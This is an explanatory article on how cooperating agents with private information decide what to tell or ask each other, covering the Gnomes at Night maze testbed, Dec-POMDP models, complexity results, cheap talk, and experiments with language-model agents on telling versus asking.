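# How cooperating AI agents with private information reveal or withhold it through language

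## What is a cooperative game with private information?

A cooperative game with private information is a task in which two or more agents want the same result, but each of them knows something that its partners do not. The agents may be people, robots or computer programs. Usually they can talk, and how well they do depends heavily on what they tell each other. (Game theorists also use "cooperative game" for the study of coalitions and binding agreements, which is a separate subject.)

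The board game Gnomes at Night is an example. The board stands upright between two players, with a magnetic gnome on each side. The magnets hold the gnomes together through the board, so they move as one token. The maze on each side has different walls from the other. According to the University of Waterloo's *Gnomes at Night*, a short rules sheet, players cannot push the gnome through a wall on their own side, but a partner who has an opening at the same spot can pull it through. Each side also shows six treasures that the other side lacks, so when the players turn over a treasure card, only one of them can find the target. They talk and gesture to guide the gnomes to it before the timer runs out.

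In *Human-Agent Cooperation in Games under Incomplete Information through Natural Language Communication*, Chen, Fried and Topcu (2024) turned the board game into a testbed in which people play with a planning program. The maze is a 9×9 grid, the players take turns moving one step, and in each of five rounds exactly one player sees the treasure.

### A maze of four squares

Four squares are enough to show the difficulty. Call the players Ada and Ben. The token starts at the top left, the treasure lies at the bottom right, and both players can see both. They take turns, Ada first. On each turn a player moves the token one square or passes, and every turn costs the pair one point. Each player sees only their own column of this table:

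| Passage | Ada's side | Ben's side |
|---|---|---|
| top left – top right | open | wall |
| top left – bottom left | open | wall |
| top right – bottom right | wall | open |
| bottom left – bottom right | wall | wall |

Neither player can reach the treasure alone. Ada can leave the start but can never enter the last square. Ben can enter the last square only from above, and he cannot leave the start. If Ada first moves right, Ben moves down and the pair finishes in two turns. If she first moves down, Ben is stuck and passes, Ada moves back up, Ben passes again, Ada moves right and Ben moves down, for a total of six turns. Both first moves look equally good to Ada. If she tosses a coin, the pair needs four turns on average. One sentence from Ben before she moves would reduce that to two, not counting any penalty for sending it.

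Larger mazes have several such dependencies in a row. *Learning to Coordinate without Communication under Incomplete Information* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a T-shaped enclosure surrounds the token on one player's side. The partner has to move the token right to free it, and later has to move it down before the first player can continue to the goal.

### Two formal models

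Ada and Ben have a common payoff, a single reward that all agents receive equally, so none gains at another's expense. They also hold different private information (here, the wall maps), a condition called information asymmetry. A related term, partial observability, means that what an agent sees is not enough to determine the state of the world.

The standard model of a team in this position is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, write it for two agents as M = ⟨S, A₁, A₂, P, R, Ω₁, Ω₂, O, T⟩, where:

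- S is a finite set of states of the world, including a starting state.
- A₁ and A₂ are the actions open to each agent.
- P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) is the probability that the world moves from state s to state s′ when the agents take actions a₁ and a₂.
- R(s, a₁, a₂, s′) is the reward to the team as a whole. There is only one R, which makes the payoff common.
- Ω₁ and Ω₂ are the observations each agent can receive, and O(o₁, o₂ | s, a₁, a₂, s′) is the probability that they receive o₁ and o₂.
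- T is the number of time steps.

In the running example, two robots try to meet on a grid as soon as possible. Each robot sees its own coordinates but not the other's. Together, the two observations determine the full state, but neither robot ever knows it. A local policy specifies one robot's action after each sequence of observations it might have had. Solving the problem means finding the pair of local policies with the highest expected total reward.

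This is much harder than planning for one agent. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013, first presented in 2000) that the problem is complete for nondeterministic exponential time with as few as two agents. No polynomial-time algorithm can exist for it, and an exact solution most likely takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. Their proof uses a game in which the environment picks two positions on a huge grid and shows one to each agent, and each agent names a tile for the position it saw. The agents avoid a penalty only if the two tiles could belong to one consistent tiling. Since neither agent knows what the other saw, each needs a tile for every position, and that tile must fit any tile its partner might name. Goldman and Zilberstein found that adding communication left the worst-case complexity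 unchanged in every class of problem they analysed.

Chen, Fried and Topcu model the maze differently, as a shared-control game, which is a tuple Γ = (S, s_init, s_final, Aᴱ, Aᴴ, 𝒯ᴱ, 𝒯ᴴ). E is the "ego" player, whose behaviour the researchers design, and H is its human partner. S is the set of states, s_init is the start and s_final is the goal. Aᴱ and Aᴴ are the players' action sets. Each player's transition function, 𝒯ᴱ or 𝒯ᴴ, gives the square where the token lands when that player takes a given action in a given square. Each player knows only their own transition function. A reward function R(s, a) gives both players the same reward after every move. With Ada as E and Ben as H, S holds the four squares, 𝒯ᴱ(top left, right) is the top-right square, and 𝒯ᴴ(top left, right) is undefined because Ben has a wall there.

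The two models differ in what a player does not know. A robot in the meeting problem knows how its partner can move but not where the partner is. Ada knows where the token is but not which way Ben can move it.

In theory, one can turn the second kind of ignorance into the first by treating Ben's wall map as a fixed part of the state that only Ben observes. This is manageable for four squares, since four passages allow just 16 possible maps. But a 9×9 grid has 144 passages between neighbouring squares, which allow 2¹⁴⁴ possible maps, or about 2 × 10⁴³. *Human-Agent Coordination in Games under Incomplete Information via Multi-Step Intent* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) points out that existing search methods handled states that a player cannot see, but not moves that a player does not know about. Abilities are also hard to learn by watching. If Ben moves down from a square, Ada knows that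 the passage is open, but if he doesn't, she can't tell whether he has a wall there or just didn't try.

### What can be private, and what partners can say

Wall maps are one case of private *abilities*, but partners can also hold different *facts*. *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) presents a tabletop puzzle in which two agents sort objects into four bins. Rules such as "these two objects belong in the same bin" determine a single correct arrangement, and dropping any one rule would allow a second. The rules are divided between the agents, and neither knows which ones the other received. The agents also differ in ability, since each can reach only two of the bins and has to pass objects across the middle of the table.

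*Views* are private when partners look at the same situation from different places, as the two robots do. In the card game Hanabi, an extreme case, players hold their cards facing outwards, so each player sees every hand except their own.

Finally, a *goal* can be private. In the version by Chen, Zhu and colleagues, only one player, the "seeker", knows where the token has to go, and the "helper" has to work it out. Both players gain equally when the token arrives, so the private goal does not create a conflict of interest.

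Five speech moves cover most of what partners do about all this, and Ada and Ben can use each of them:

- **Providing** is telling a partner something without being asked. Ben mentions that he can go down from the top-right square.
- **Seeking** is asking for something the partner may know. Ada asks Ben where he can get into the bottom-right square.
- A **proposal** suggests an action. Ben suggests that Ada go right.
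- **Acceptance** is agreement to a proposal.
- A **rejection** refuses one, with or without a reason. Ada has moved down and asks Ben to go right, and he answers that he can't because of a wall.

A player can also withhold information, which means staying silent about something relevant. Actions carry information too. If Ben passes at the bottom-left square, Ada can guess he is stuck there.

Experimenters rarely allow all five moves. Agents in the puzzle by Peng and colleagues can share or request rules but not propose actions, and each message uses up a move just as placing an object does. Chen, Fried and Topcu reduce every chat message in their maze to one of nine labels, which they call flags: the five actions (right, up, left, down and staying put), acceptance, rejection, inquiry and none. An action flag works as a proposal. There is no flag for volunteering a fact, so agents state facts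 only when they answer a question or give a reason for a refusal.

Providing information could be enough in principle, since Goldman and Zilberstein showed that exchanging observations suffices for optimal control when agents can communicate directly. But unlike Ada and Ben, their agents plan together beforehand, so each already knows how the other will use an observation.

### How bargaining differs

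*Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes mixed-motive games by giving each player a weight α between 0 and 1. The player's payoff is α times their individual payoff plus (1 − α) times a shared team payoff. α is zero for every player in a common-payoff game and well above zero in bargaining.

The meeting-scheduling game in *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers* (Gemp, Patel and colleagues, 2024) is only partly cooperative, because the two players must agree on a day to earn anything but may prefer different days. Each player has a private list of free days and a private value for every day. They exchange messages, and if they agree on a day, each earns the value they gave it. A player who is free on Monday and Tuesday and much prefers Tuesday has a reason to keep quiet about Monday. Ben has no such reason to hide a wall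 from Ada, because he loses the same point she does for every turn she wastes.

This changes how a listener should interpret a message. In a trade, a refusal may mean "not at that price", and the sensible reply may be to hold out. Ben's refusal means that he has a wall, or at least believes he does, so Ada can take it at face value and plan around it.

A common payoff removes the motive to mislead, but it doesn't guarantee that partners communicate well, or at all. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster et al., 2019) describes a stable outcome in which no player sends useful messages and no player listens. No player gains by changing alone, because anyone who started sending useful messages would be ignored and anyone who started listening would learn nothing. The players can therefore stay in this outcome even though all of them would be better off in a different one.

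### Fixed hints and free language

Hanabi's limits on speech also make planning easier, because they leave each player few options. The deck has five colours and five ranks, and the team tries to play each colour in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint, which names one colour or one rank and points out every matching card in a partner's hand. Each hint uses one of eight shared tokens, which the team regains mainly by discarding. With two players and five cards each, a player has at most 20 options: five cards to play, five to discard and ten hints.

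A program can examine every one of those. *Planning, Inference and Pragmatics in Sequential Language Games* (2018) gives a typical method for choosing what to say by looking ahead. The value of a conversation h is V(h) = Σₐ π(a | h) · V(h, a), the average of its values after each possible next move a, weighted by the probability π that the player makes that move. The calculation repeats this for a limited number of moves and then scores the final position. Looking three moves ahead with 20 options per move produces 8,000 sequences. With 1,000 possible sentences per move it produces a billion, and real language has no fixed list of sentences to search.

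In addition to the problem of size, sentences need interpreting before a planner can use them, whereas the rules of Hanabi guarantee that a hint is true and make clear which cards it covers. Chen, Fried and Topcu used OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, now long superseded, to translate chat messages into their nine flags. It chose the right flag about 74% of the time.

Even with fixed hints, though, much of a hint's meaning lies outside its literal content. If Ada points out Ben's only red card when she could have given a hint that looked more useful, Ben may infer that he should play it. That reasoning is still hard when players choose from a short list of moves. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 17 language models that picked their Hanabi moves from a supplied list. The best models, all from 2025 or earlier, averaged roughly 15 to 18 points, compared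 with about 18 to 23 for experienced human players.

Systems that plan with free language usually choose from a short list of options instead of from all possible sentences. In the bargaining games of Gemp and colleagues, a solver chooses from a finite set of instructions, such as which day to propose or whether to sound assertive, and a language model writes the actual message. The nine maze flags are also a list of this kind. The planner cannot reason about anything missing from the list. A message that asks for "right and then down" becomes the single flag for right. Ben's most informative sentence, that he can go down from the top-right square, has no flag while the token is still at the start. He can get the same result by proposing that Ada move right, but she has to follow the suggestion without learning why.

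## When is it worth a turn to tell a partner something?

A message is worth sending when the team gains more from it than it loses by sending it. The gain, called the *value of communication*, is the team's expected payoff with the message minus its expected payoff without it, before any deduction for sending. In the four-square maze, where Ada would otherwise toss a coin, Ben's sentence cuts the average from four turns to two. The sentence is worth two points, so he should send it if the deduction is less than two.

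Economists worked on this problem early. Radner and Marschak set out team theory in *Team Decision Problems* (1955) and developed it in the book *Economic Theory of Teams*. Team theory is the study of how to provide information efficiently and divide it among decision-makers with the same interests and beliefs. In its original form, each team member sees some function of the state of the world and acts on it. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2011, first published in 2002) added noisy observations, memory and messages. In each round of its model, every agent makes an observation, sends a message and then acts.

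### Free messages cannot hurt a team that plays its best

Pynadath and Tambe proved that when messages are free, no policy beats one in which every agent reports everything it observes. Their proof works by imitation:

1. Take any other scheme. The agents may stay silent, report half of what they see or even lie. Call the team's expected total reward under this scheme K.
2. Now let every agent report all its observations. Each agent then holds everyone's observations, so it can work out which messages the old scheme would have produced, and therefore what it would have known under that scheme.
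3. Let each agent take the action that the old scheme prescribes for that smaller body of knowledge. The team then behaves exactly as before, move for move, and earns K.
4. The best policy under full reporting is at least as good as this imitation, so it earns at least K.

Ada can still toss her coin after Ben has spoken. If ignoring him were best, she would ignore him, and the pair would be no worse off than if he had said nothing.

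The result depends on several assumptions. Messages carry no penalty and use up no turn. A message can contain an agent's whole observation, and it arrives at once and without errors. The agents remember everything they have seen and heard, which they need in step 2 to reconstruct the old scheme's messages from the beginning. The model is common knowledge, so everyone knows how everyone else will interpret a message. The agents also follow the best joint policy for the information they have. Extra information can do harm when one of these assumptions fails, as a later section discusses.

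The theorem also allows for messages that don't help. Pynadath and Tambe point out that communication makes no difference if every agent already sees the whole state, or if no agent sees anything. Between those extremes, a message has value only if it changes what somebody does, so Ben's message doesn't help if Ada was going to move right anyway.

### What a message has to save

Suppose Ada faces n corridors, exactly one of which is open. Ben knows which one, but Ada considers each equally likely. Trying a corridor takes one turn, and a message from Ben takes c turns.

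Without a message, the open corridor is equally likely to be any of the n she tries, from first to last, so she needs (1 + 2 + … + n)/n = (n + 1)/2 tries on average. With a message she needs one. The message therefore saves an average of (n − 1)/2 turns, and the net gain is (n − 1)/2 − c.

If a message takes one turn, as in the tabletop puzzle by Peng and colleagues, telling her is worthwhile only when there are more than three corridors. With three, the pair breaks even. With four they gain half a turn, and with ten they gain three and a half. The threshold is lower when mistakes waste more turns. In the four-square maze, Ada has only two options, but the wrong one wastes four turns instead of one, so the message saves ½ × 4 = 2 turns on average.

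A skewed prior changes the answer. Suppose one corridor, the favourite, is open with probability p, and the others share the remaining probability equally. Ada tries the favourite first. If it is closed, she wastes n/2 tries on average, including the one on the favourite, so her expected waste is (1 − p) × n/2. With ten corridors and p = 0.9, that is half a turn. If a message takes one turn, a rule that Ben always speaks would therefore lose half a turn on average. With ten corridors, the rule saves turns only if p is below 0.8.

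But Ben doesn't have to follow such a rule, because he can see which corridor is open. He should keep quiet when it is the favourite. When it isn't, Ada would waste five tries on average without a message, so a one-turn message saves the pair four turns. If he speaks only in those cases, they save 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 turns on average. If Ada knows his rule, she can also infer from his silence that the favourite is open.

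By the same reasoning, the threshold of three applies only when Ben can't predict the order in which Ada will try the corridors. If he knows that she goes from left to right, he can choose to speak only when the rightmost of three is open, which happens a third of the time. Speaking then uses one turn and saves two tries. Ada doesn't know which corridor is open, so she can't be as selective about asking, and this matters for the choice between asking and telling.

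A speaker may also be unsure what the partner already knows. Pynadath and Tambe describe how STEAM, a program for coordinating teams of agents, handles this when one agent sees that the team has reached its goal but its teammates may not have noticed and may keep working. The agent announces the fact if τ × C_mt > C_c, where τ is the probability that some teammates haven't noticed, C_mt is the penalty for the resulting confusion and C_c is the penalty for sending the message. If there is a 30% chance that a partner will waste five turns, the expected loss is 1.5 turns, so a one-turn message is worth sending. An earlier design by Jennings had agents announce the fact every time.

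STEAM's designers supply the three numbers in advance for each goal. Pynadath and Tambe derived a more exact test. It compares the expected reward from speaking with the expected reward from never mentioning the fact, given the time, which agent is deciding and everything that agent has observed. It takes far more computation because it has to consider how the rest of the task might unfold.

### A model with a price list for messages

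Goldman and Zilberstein's Dec-POMDP-Com extends the Dec-POMDP tuple with Σ, the alphabet of messages, and C_Σ, the cost of each message. Σ includes a null message, which represents staying silent and has zero cost. The cost of any other message can represent bandwidth, the effort of computing the message or the risk that a competitor overhears it.

In each step the agents act, observe and then send a message. Each agent's policy therefore has one part that selects actions and another that selects messages, both based on what the agent has observed and heard. Goldman and Zilberstein also assume that when one agent starts an exchange, both reveal their observations and the team incurs a single penalty.

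Their result that agents need only exchange observations depends on two conditions. The agents' observations must together determine the state, so that sharing them leaves nothing more to say, and every message must carry the same penalty, so that saying less has no advantage. Under these conditions, an agent only ever needs to send its latest observation or nothing, so it only has to decide whether to speak now.

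Between agents that have planned together, commitments, instructions and feedback therefore cannot improve on plain observations.

The assumption that every message takes the same resources to send fits ordinary language poorly. Goldman and Zilberstein give the example of a robot that could use fewer resources by sending one coordinate instead of two, or just its distance from a known landmark. Similarly, Ben would need a very long message to describe all his walls on a 9×9 grid, but only a short sentence to describe the one passage Ada needs. He then has to decide which facts are relevant, and he can't use the theorem to do that.

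### How hard it is to plan what to say

The general problem is NEXP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in NEXP (nondeterministic exponential time). A computer can check a proposed solution to any problem in this class in exponential time, though the solution itself may be exponentially long.

The difficulty comes from the size of a local policy, which needs an entry for every sequence of observations. With two possible observations per step, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences of ten steps. If the agent chooses between two actions after each sequence, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible policies, or about 10³⁰⁸, and adding an eleventh step squares that number.

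Adding messages at a price doesn't ease the worst case. The price might be so high that the agents can never afford to speak, and then they face the original problem. Free messages are different, as Pynadath and Tambe's results show:

| What the agents observe | No messages, or messages at a price | Free messages |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent sees the whole state | P-complete | P-complete |
| Their observations together determine the state | NEXP-complete | P-complete |
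| Their observations together leave the state uncertain | NEXP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| No agent sees anything | NP-complete | NP-complete |

P-complete problems can be solved in polynomial time. PSPACE-complete problems need only polynomial memory but may take a great deal of time. The improvement follows from the theorem about free messages, because agents that report everything at every step act as a single agent with all their observations, so ordinary single-agent planning is enough. If Ada and Ben could swap complete wall maps for free, they would face a simple route-finding problem on 81 squares.

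Goldman and Zilberstein agree about free communication. Their claim that communication leaves the worst-case complexity unchanged applies to communication that has a cost. They also found that some problems with costly communication are easier. If neither robot's movements or observations affect the other's, and their observations together determine the state, the problem is NP-complete with or without messages. A polynomial-time problem can still be impractical, because the time is polynomial in the number of states, which can be enormous.

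### When to talk: the myopic-greedy rule

Exact planning is usually infeasible, so Goldman and Zilberstein developed approximations in *Communication-Based Decomposition Mechanisms for Decentralized MDPs* (2011, first published in 2008). One of them, the myopic-greedy rule, determines only when to talk. They tested it on a 10×10 grid version of the robots' meeting problem.

An attempted move succeeds with probability P, and otherwise the robot stays where it is. A robot that needs d successful moves takes d/P turns on average, so three squares take 7.5 turns when P is 0.4. Whenever the robots exchange positions, they agree to meet halfway between those positions. If one robot then happens to advance quickly while the other is stuck, the agreed point is no longer halfway between them. The robots could save time by choosing a new one, but they can find this out only by talking.

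If the robots exchange information too early, there is little to correct, but if they do it too late, a robot is left walking towards, or waiting at, a badly placed meeting point. Delaying also helps when each message carries a large penalty, since the robots may meet in the meantime without needing to send one.

The robots plan as follows:

1. For every possible distance between them, they compute the expected cost of never talking.
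2. They compute the expected cost of moving until time t, exchanging positions once if they have not yet met, and never talking again.
3. They compare these costs for different values of t and store a time to talk for each distance.
4. When they do talk, they reset the clock and look up the time for their new distance.

The rule is myopic because each decision ignores possible later exchanges, even though step 4 allows them. This shortcut keeps the computation polynomial.

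The robots should wait longer to talk when a message carries a larger penalty or when they are farther apart. With P = 0.4 and a distance of 5 squares, they should talk at time 2 if the penalty for a message is a tenth of the penalty for a turn, at time 4 if the two are equal, and at time 9 if the message penalty is ten times as large. With that largest penalty and a distance of 12 squares, they should wait until time 16.

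Goldman and Zilberstein averaged 1,000 simulated runs for each setting. At P = 0.4, silent robots had a joint cost of 51.5. Robots that exchanged positions on every turn for free had a joint cost of 37.3, with 18.7 exchanges per run. At a message price of one, the myopic-greedy robots did almost as well, with a joint cost of 37.8 and 3.9 exchanges per run.

These totals seem to leave out the penalty for sending messages. If the 37.8 included 3.9 points for messages, the myopic-greedy robots would have met sooner than robots that always knew each other's positions. Adding the penalties gives about 41.7 for the myopic-greedy rule and 56.0 for talking on every turn, so talking on every turn is worse than silence. With a penalty of ten per message, the myopic-greedy rule still beats silence, by 44.8 to 51.5. But when moves succeed 80% of the time and the penalty is ten, the rule's corrected total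 is 25.5, which is worse than the 24.3 for silence.

In the same work, Goldman and Zilberstein tried a broader method that chooses both each agent's next local goal and the time until the next exchange. They applied it to two unreliable machines, one making two types of cereal box and the other making the matching cereals. Careful timing is mainly useful when the penalty for sending a message is high. When both machines succeeded 20% of the time and each message carried a one-point penalty, the method lost 19.6 points on average, compared with 27.0 for machines that communicated constantly. With a penalty of 0.1, the difference almost disappeared (17.8 against 18.0), and with more reliable machines constant communication did slightly better.

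### When the chance to talk depends on where the agents are

In these models, an agent can always speak if it accepts the penalty for doing so. Real teams can sometimes communicate only from certain places. A rescue crew may lose contact behind a hill, or jamming may cut off one area. *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray, 2026) models teams whose opportunities to communicate depend on the state and on their own actions. Agents pool their whole histories of actions and observations when they can communicate, and otherwise each acts on its own history. A good plan may therefore send an agent somewhere partly because it will be able to communicate there.

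Al-Husseini and colleagues proved that their model is equivalent to the Dec-POMDP-Com, and it is likewise NEXP-complete. They also wrote an exact planning algorithm and used it on small test problems to compare the best achievable scores with no sharing, sharing in certain situations, and constant sharing. In the table, the number of steps is how far ahead the algorithm planned.

| Task | When the agents can share | No sharing | Some sharing | Constant sharing |
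|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a tiger behind one of two doors, 10 steps | With 75% probability when both listen | 15.18 | 34.72 | 60.51 |
| Fighting fires in three houses, 5 steps | When both are at the same house | −7.07 | −7.07 | −6.98 |
| Pushing boxes, 4 steps | When both are on a marked square | 98.59 | 99.56 | 99.56 |
| Mars rovers, 5 steps | Near an unfinished survey site | 13.27 | 13.27 | 14.39 |
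| Mars rovers, 5 steps | Near an unfinished drill site | 13.27 | 14.39 | 14.39 |
| Evacuating a patient by air and sea, 7 steps | At certain moments near pickup and drop-off | 3.27 | 6.36 | 6.62 |

In the firefighting task, even constant sharing gains less than 0.1, so communication is hardly worth arranging. The Mars results are more informative because the two rows differ only in where the rovers can talk. Sharing near the drill sites, where both rovers must work at once, is worth as much as constant sharing, while sharing near the survey sites, where one rover can work alone, is worth nothing. The value of a channel depends on whether it is open when the partners have to coordinate. These problems are tiny, with at most 512 states, and the planner knows in advance how the chances to communicate arise.

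### A shared goal does not settle what messages mean

So far the agents have known how to interpret each other, but a common payoff does not guarantee this. Game theorists study this problem using models of *cheap talk*, meaning messages that don't directly affect payoffs and don't commit anyone to anything.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) presents the classic model. A sender knows a number that the receiver does not. The sender transmits a signal, and the receiver takes an action that affects them both, though their interests may differ. Crawford and Sobel showed that in equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, the sender divides the possible numbers into intervals and in effect reports only which interval contains the true one. A corrigendum by Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected errors in the proof that such equilibria exist,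 and the theorem still holds. The main idea is that the players can transmit more information when their preferences align more closely (Columbia University lecture slides).

Agents with exactly the same goal can communicate fully, but they won't necessarily do so. Suppose one of two corridors is open, each with equal probability, and only Ben knows which. He can say "left" or "right" to Ada without penalty. She needs one try if he names the open corridor and she goes there, or if he names the closed one and she goes to the other. If he picks a word at random and she ignores him, she needs 1.5 tries on average.

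All of these are equilibria, including the last, which game theorists call a *babbling equilibrium*. The Hanabi players who neither send useful hints nor listen for them are also stuck in one. The Columbia slides describe a babbling equilibrium in a group hunt that succeeds only if everyone joins. The hunters vote beforehand on whether to go, and the slides note that "Yes" and "No" are "purely conventions".

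Partners with different conventions can do worse than partners who never talk. If Ben uses the words normally and Ada reverses them, she always picks the wrong corridor first and needs two tries. The theorem about free messages still holds, because it compares the best joint policies and assumes that the agents know how to interpret each other's messages. Agents that plan together can choose a convention, but strangers need one they already share, such as English. Even then, Ada has to believe that Ben is using it and that his words are worth acting on.

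When each message uses up a turn, it is harder for agents who aren't communicating to start. If messages don't use a turn, Ben loses nothing by telling the truth to a partner who ignores him, and she may eventually notice that his messages match the open corridor. But if each message does use a turn, he does better to stop sending them, so she never gets the evidence she would need to learn to listen.

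## Should the agent who knows speak up, or the agent who needs ask?

Even partners who understand and trust each other have to settle who speaks first. An agent that holds a fact often can't tell whether anyone needs it. An agent that needs a fact may not know whether its partner has it, or which of several partners to ask. (Sometimes it doesn't even realise that anything is missing, which a later section discusses.)

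*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Designing Proactive Communication in Multi-Agent Teamwork* (Zhang, Volz and colleagues, 2004) treats telling and asking as two linked decisions. An agent that has just learned something can tell its partner or stay silent. An agent that needs something can ask, wait for its partner to speak, or carry on with an old value. In the paper's example, a carrier searches a grid for moving monsters, and fighters go and shoot them. The carrier doesn't know when a fighter will next need a location, and a fighter doesn't know when the carrier will next have one.

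As in the earlier models, the agents weigh the value of information against the burden of sending messages. Here the information is worth less if the fighter has to wait for it or if the location is out of date. Each agent records how long its partner usually goes between needs or between discoveries, uses this to guess the partner's timing, and then works through the partner's decision as well as its own. Zhang and colleagues proposed this method without testing it, but much of the trade-off already appears in a simpler model that only counts messages.

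### Counting messages

Suppose Ben knows m facts and Ada needs one of them. He doesn't know which one, so he tells her one fact per message, in random order, until she has it. As with Ada's tries at the corridors, this takes (m + 1)/2 messages on average, or 5.5 for ten facts. If Ada asks instead, they need two messages, her question and his answer. Asking takes fewer messages on average when m is above 3.

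This assumes that Ada can name what she is missing. In an example from *MASBench* (2026), a benchmark for teams of language models, the agents have to say which of two people has won more of certain awards. One agent asks its partner for the award counts it is missing and corrects its answer. If Ada can only ask "What do you know?", she uses up a message and Ben still has to guess what she needs.

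The threshold of three moves when the details change:

| Change to the example | Messages if Ben tells | Messages if Ada asks | Asking takes fewer when |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (m + 1)/2 | 2 | m > 3 |
| Ada needs k facts and asks for each one separately | k(m + 1)/(k + 1) | 2k | m > 2k + 1 |
| Ben's first guess is right with probability q | 1 + (1 − q)m/2 | 2 | m > 2/(1 − q) |
| A question gets a useful answer with probability a | (m + 1)/2 | 2/a | m > 4/a − 1 |
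| Ben has one fact, which Ada needs with probability r | 1 | 2r | r < ½ |

If Ada needs three of Ben's six facts, telling takes 5.25 messages on average and asking takes 6. Once she needs about half of what he knows, he may as well tell her everything. Telling also works well when Ben is good at guessing what she needs. If his first guess is right 80% of the time, asking is better only when he has more than ten facts.

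Questions can also fail. *Beyond Perfect Teammates* (2026) describes colleagues who answer a different question from the one they heard, leave out details or never reply. If half the exchanges fail and Ada has to repeat them, the threshold rises from three facts to seven. Not knowing whom to ask has a similar effect. If one of n partners has the fact, and Ada asks them one at a time and gets a reply from each one she asks, she needs n + 1 messages on average.

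Ben has a further advantage when he can see that Ada is about to go wrong. In the earlier example with ten corridors, the favourite is open 90% of the time, and Ben saves the pair 0.4 turns on average by speaking only when it is closed. Ada can't tell in advance whether it is closed. If she asks at the start, she uses two turns to avoid an expected waste of half a turn. She does better by trying the favourite first and asking only if it is closed, but that saves 0.2 turns on average.

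### Counting length

Ben could also put all ten facts into a single message. This is better than asking if every message carries the same penalty whatever its length, but it may not be if the penalty grows with length.

Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, studied this case using a lookup task. One agent has a manual that gives a yes-or-no service decision for each of K error codes, and its partner knows which code has come up. If only the agent with the manual may speak, its message must grow in proportion to K. If the partner names the code first, the question takes log₂ K bits (rounded up) and the answer takes one. For 64 codes, that is 7 bits in total, compared with 64 bits to send every decision.

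In one test, two sizes of Qwen3.5, an open-weight language model, could use at most 64 tokens (word fragments) across all messages. Both models got all 100 cases right when the partner asked first, but only 74 when a fixed rule sent as many manual entries as would fit. Asking made no difference if the agent with the manual already knew the code.

The advantage of asking also disappeared when Chu and Shen wrote the manual in a compact code. All 64 entries then fitted within the limit, and the larger Qwen model answered every case correctly with or without a question. A manual of 1,024 entries fitted into 256 tokens, but the listening model then had to find the relevant entry itself, and it got only 22 of 25 cases right until the researchers let it reason for longer. When it asked a question first, it got all 25 right using at most 64 tokens of messages.

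Some models are also bad at asking. Gemma-4-E4B, a small Google model, left out the question in 32 of 50 exchanges. It got 35 cases right when it was supposed to ask first and 37 when the fixed rule sent part of the manual.

### Telling and asking in the tabletop puzzle

Peng and colleagues compared telling and asking directly in their puzzle about sorting objects into four bins. Most of the rules say that two objects belong in the same bin, row, column or diagonal, and one rule gives the exact bin for a single object. The game refuses any wrong placement, and the failed attempt still uses up a move. The researchers tried four settings:

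- In *provide only*, agents can share rules but cannot ask for them.
- In *seek only*, agents can ask about an object, and can share a rule only after their partner has asked about an object in it.
- In *provide and seek*, agents can share and ask freely.
- In the *silent* setting, agents can only move objects or pass.

The researchers trained three open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. A planning program produced the training examples by searching for short solutions, using only information available to the player whose turn it was. It solved each of 1,250 games with four to six objects in five ways, and the researchers sampled 1,000 of these solutions, or about 10,000 moves. They trained each model with and without written reasoning before every move. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the sample reasoning. Each trained model then played 300 new games with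 a copy of itself.

These are the success rates for Llama 3.1:

| Setting | Without verifier | With verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Provide and seek, with written reasoning | 58.7% | 89.3% |
| Seek only, with written reasoning | 56.7% | 82.7% |
| Provide only, with written reasoning | 37.0% | 65.3% |
| Silent, with written reasoning | 38.3% | 54.3% |
| Silent, without written reasoning | 84.7% | 94.3% |

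The *verifier* is a program that checks an agent's moves before the agent makes them. The model suggests four moves, and the verifier chooses the first acceptable one. It filters out impossible moves, such as reaching for a bin on the far side of the table, and useless messages, such as a rule the partner has already heard. It also combines the rules the agent knows. If one object shares a row with a second, and the second shares a column with a third, then the first and third must be on the same diagonal, so the verifier blocks any placement that contradicts this.

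Combining rules raised success the most. For provide-and-seek agents, a verifier that checked only for impossible moves raised success from 58.7% to 65.7%, and one that checked only messages raised it to 65.0%. The full verifier raised it to 89.3%. A language model and a logic program achieved that score together, and Peng and colleagues note that the logic would need rewriting for a different kind of task.

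Seeking information beat providing it for all three models without the verifier, whether or not they wrote out their reasoning. With the verifier, seeking won five of the six comparisons and practically tied the other. The benefit of doing both is less clear. Without the verifier, provide-and-seek agents' lead over seek-only agents in the table is too small to mean much, and for Llama 3 with written reasoning, seek-only agents won by 52.3% to 29.7%.

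### Why the tellers did badly

Provide-only agents wasted most of their messages repeating rules. Without the verifier, they or their partner had already shared 79% of the rules they sent, compared with 60% for provide-and-seek agents and under 1% for seek-only agents. These rates imply that a provide-only pair sent about ten messages per game, eight of which were repeats.

Eight repeats is a lot for a puzzle with six objects, which has only six rules, one to place the first object and five to connect the others. An even split gives each player three. By the message count above, telling should do at least as well as asking at that size. The planning program's results are consistent with this. Its shortest solutions relied so heavily on unprompted sharing that the researchers added solutions one or two moves longer to give the models enough examples of asking.

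Telling was therefore a good strategy, but these models carried it out badly. To tell well, an agent has to keep track of what its partner already knows and work out what would still be useful. When the partner asks a question, the agent no longer has to work out much of this itself. Peng and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, that providing information usefully is harder to learn than seeking it usefully.

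Provide-and-seek agents scored high but asked few questions. Without the verifier, the error rates imply about one question every two games, compared with two per game for seek-only pairs. They mostly told each other things, as provide-only agents did, but repeated themselves less.

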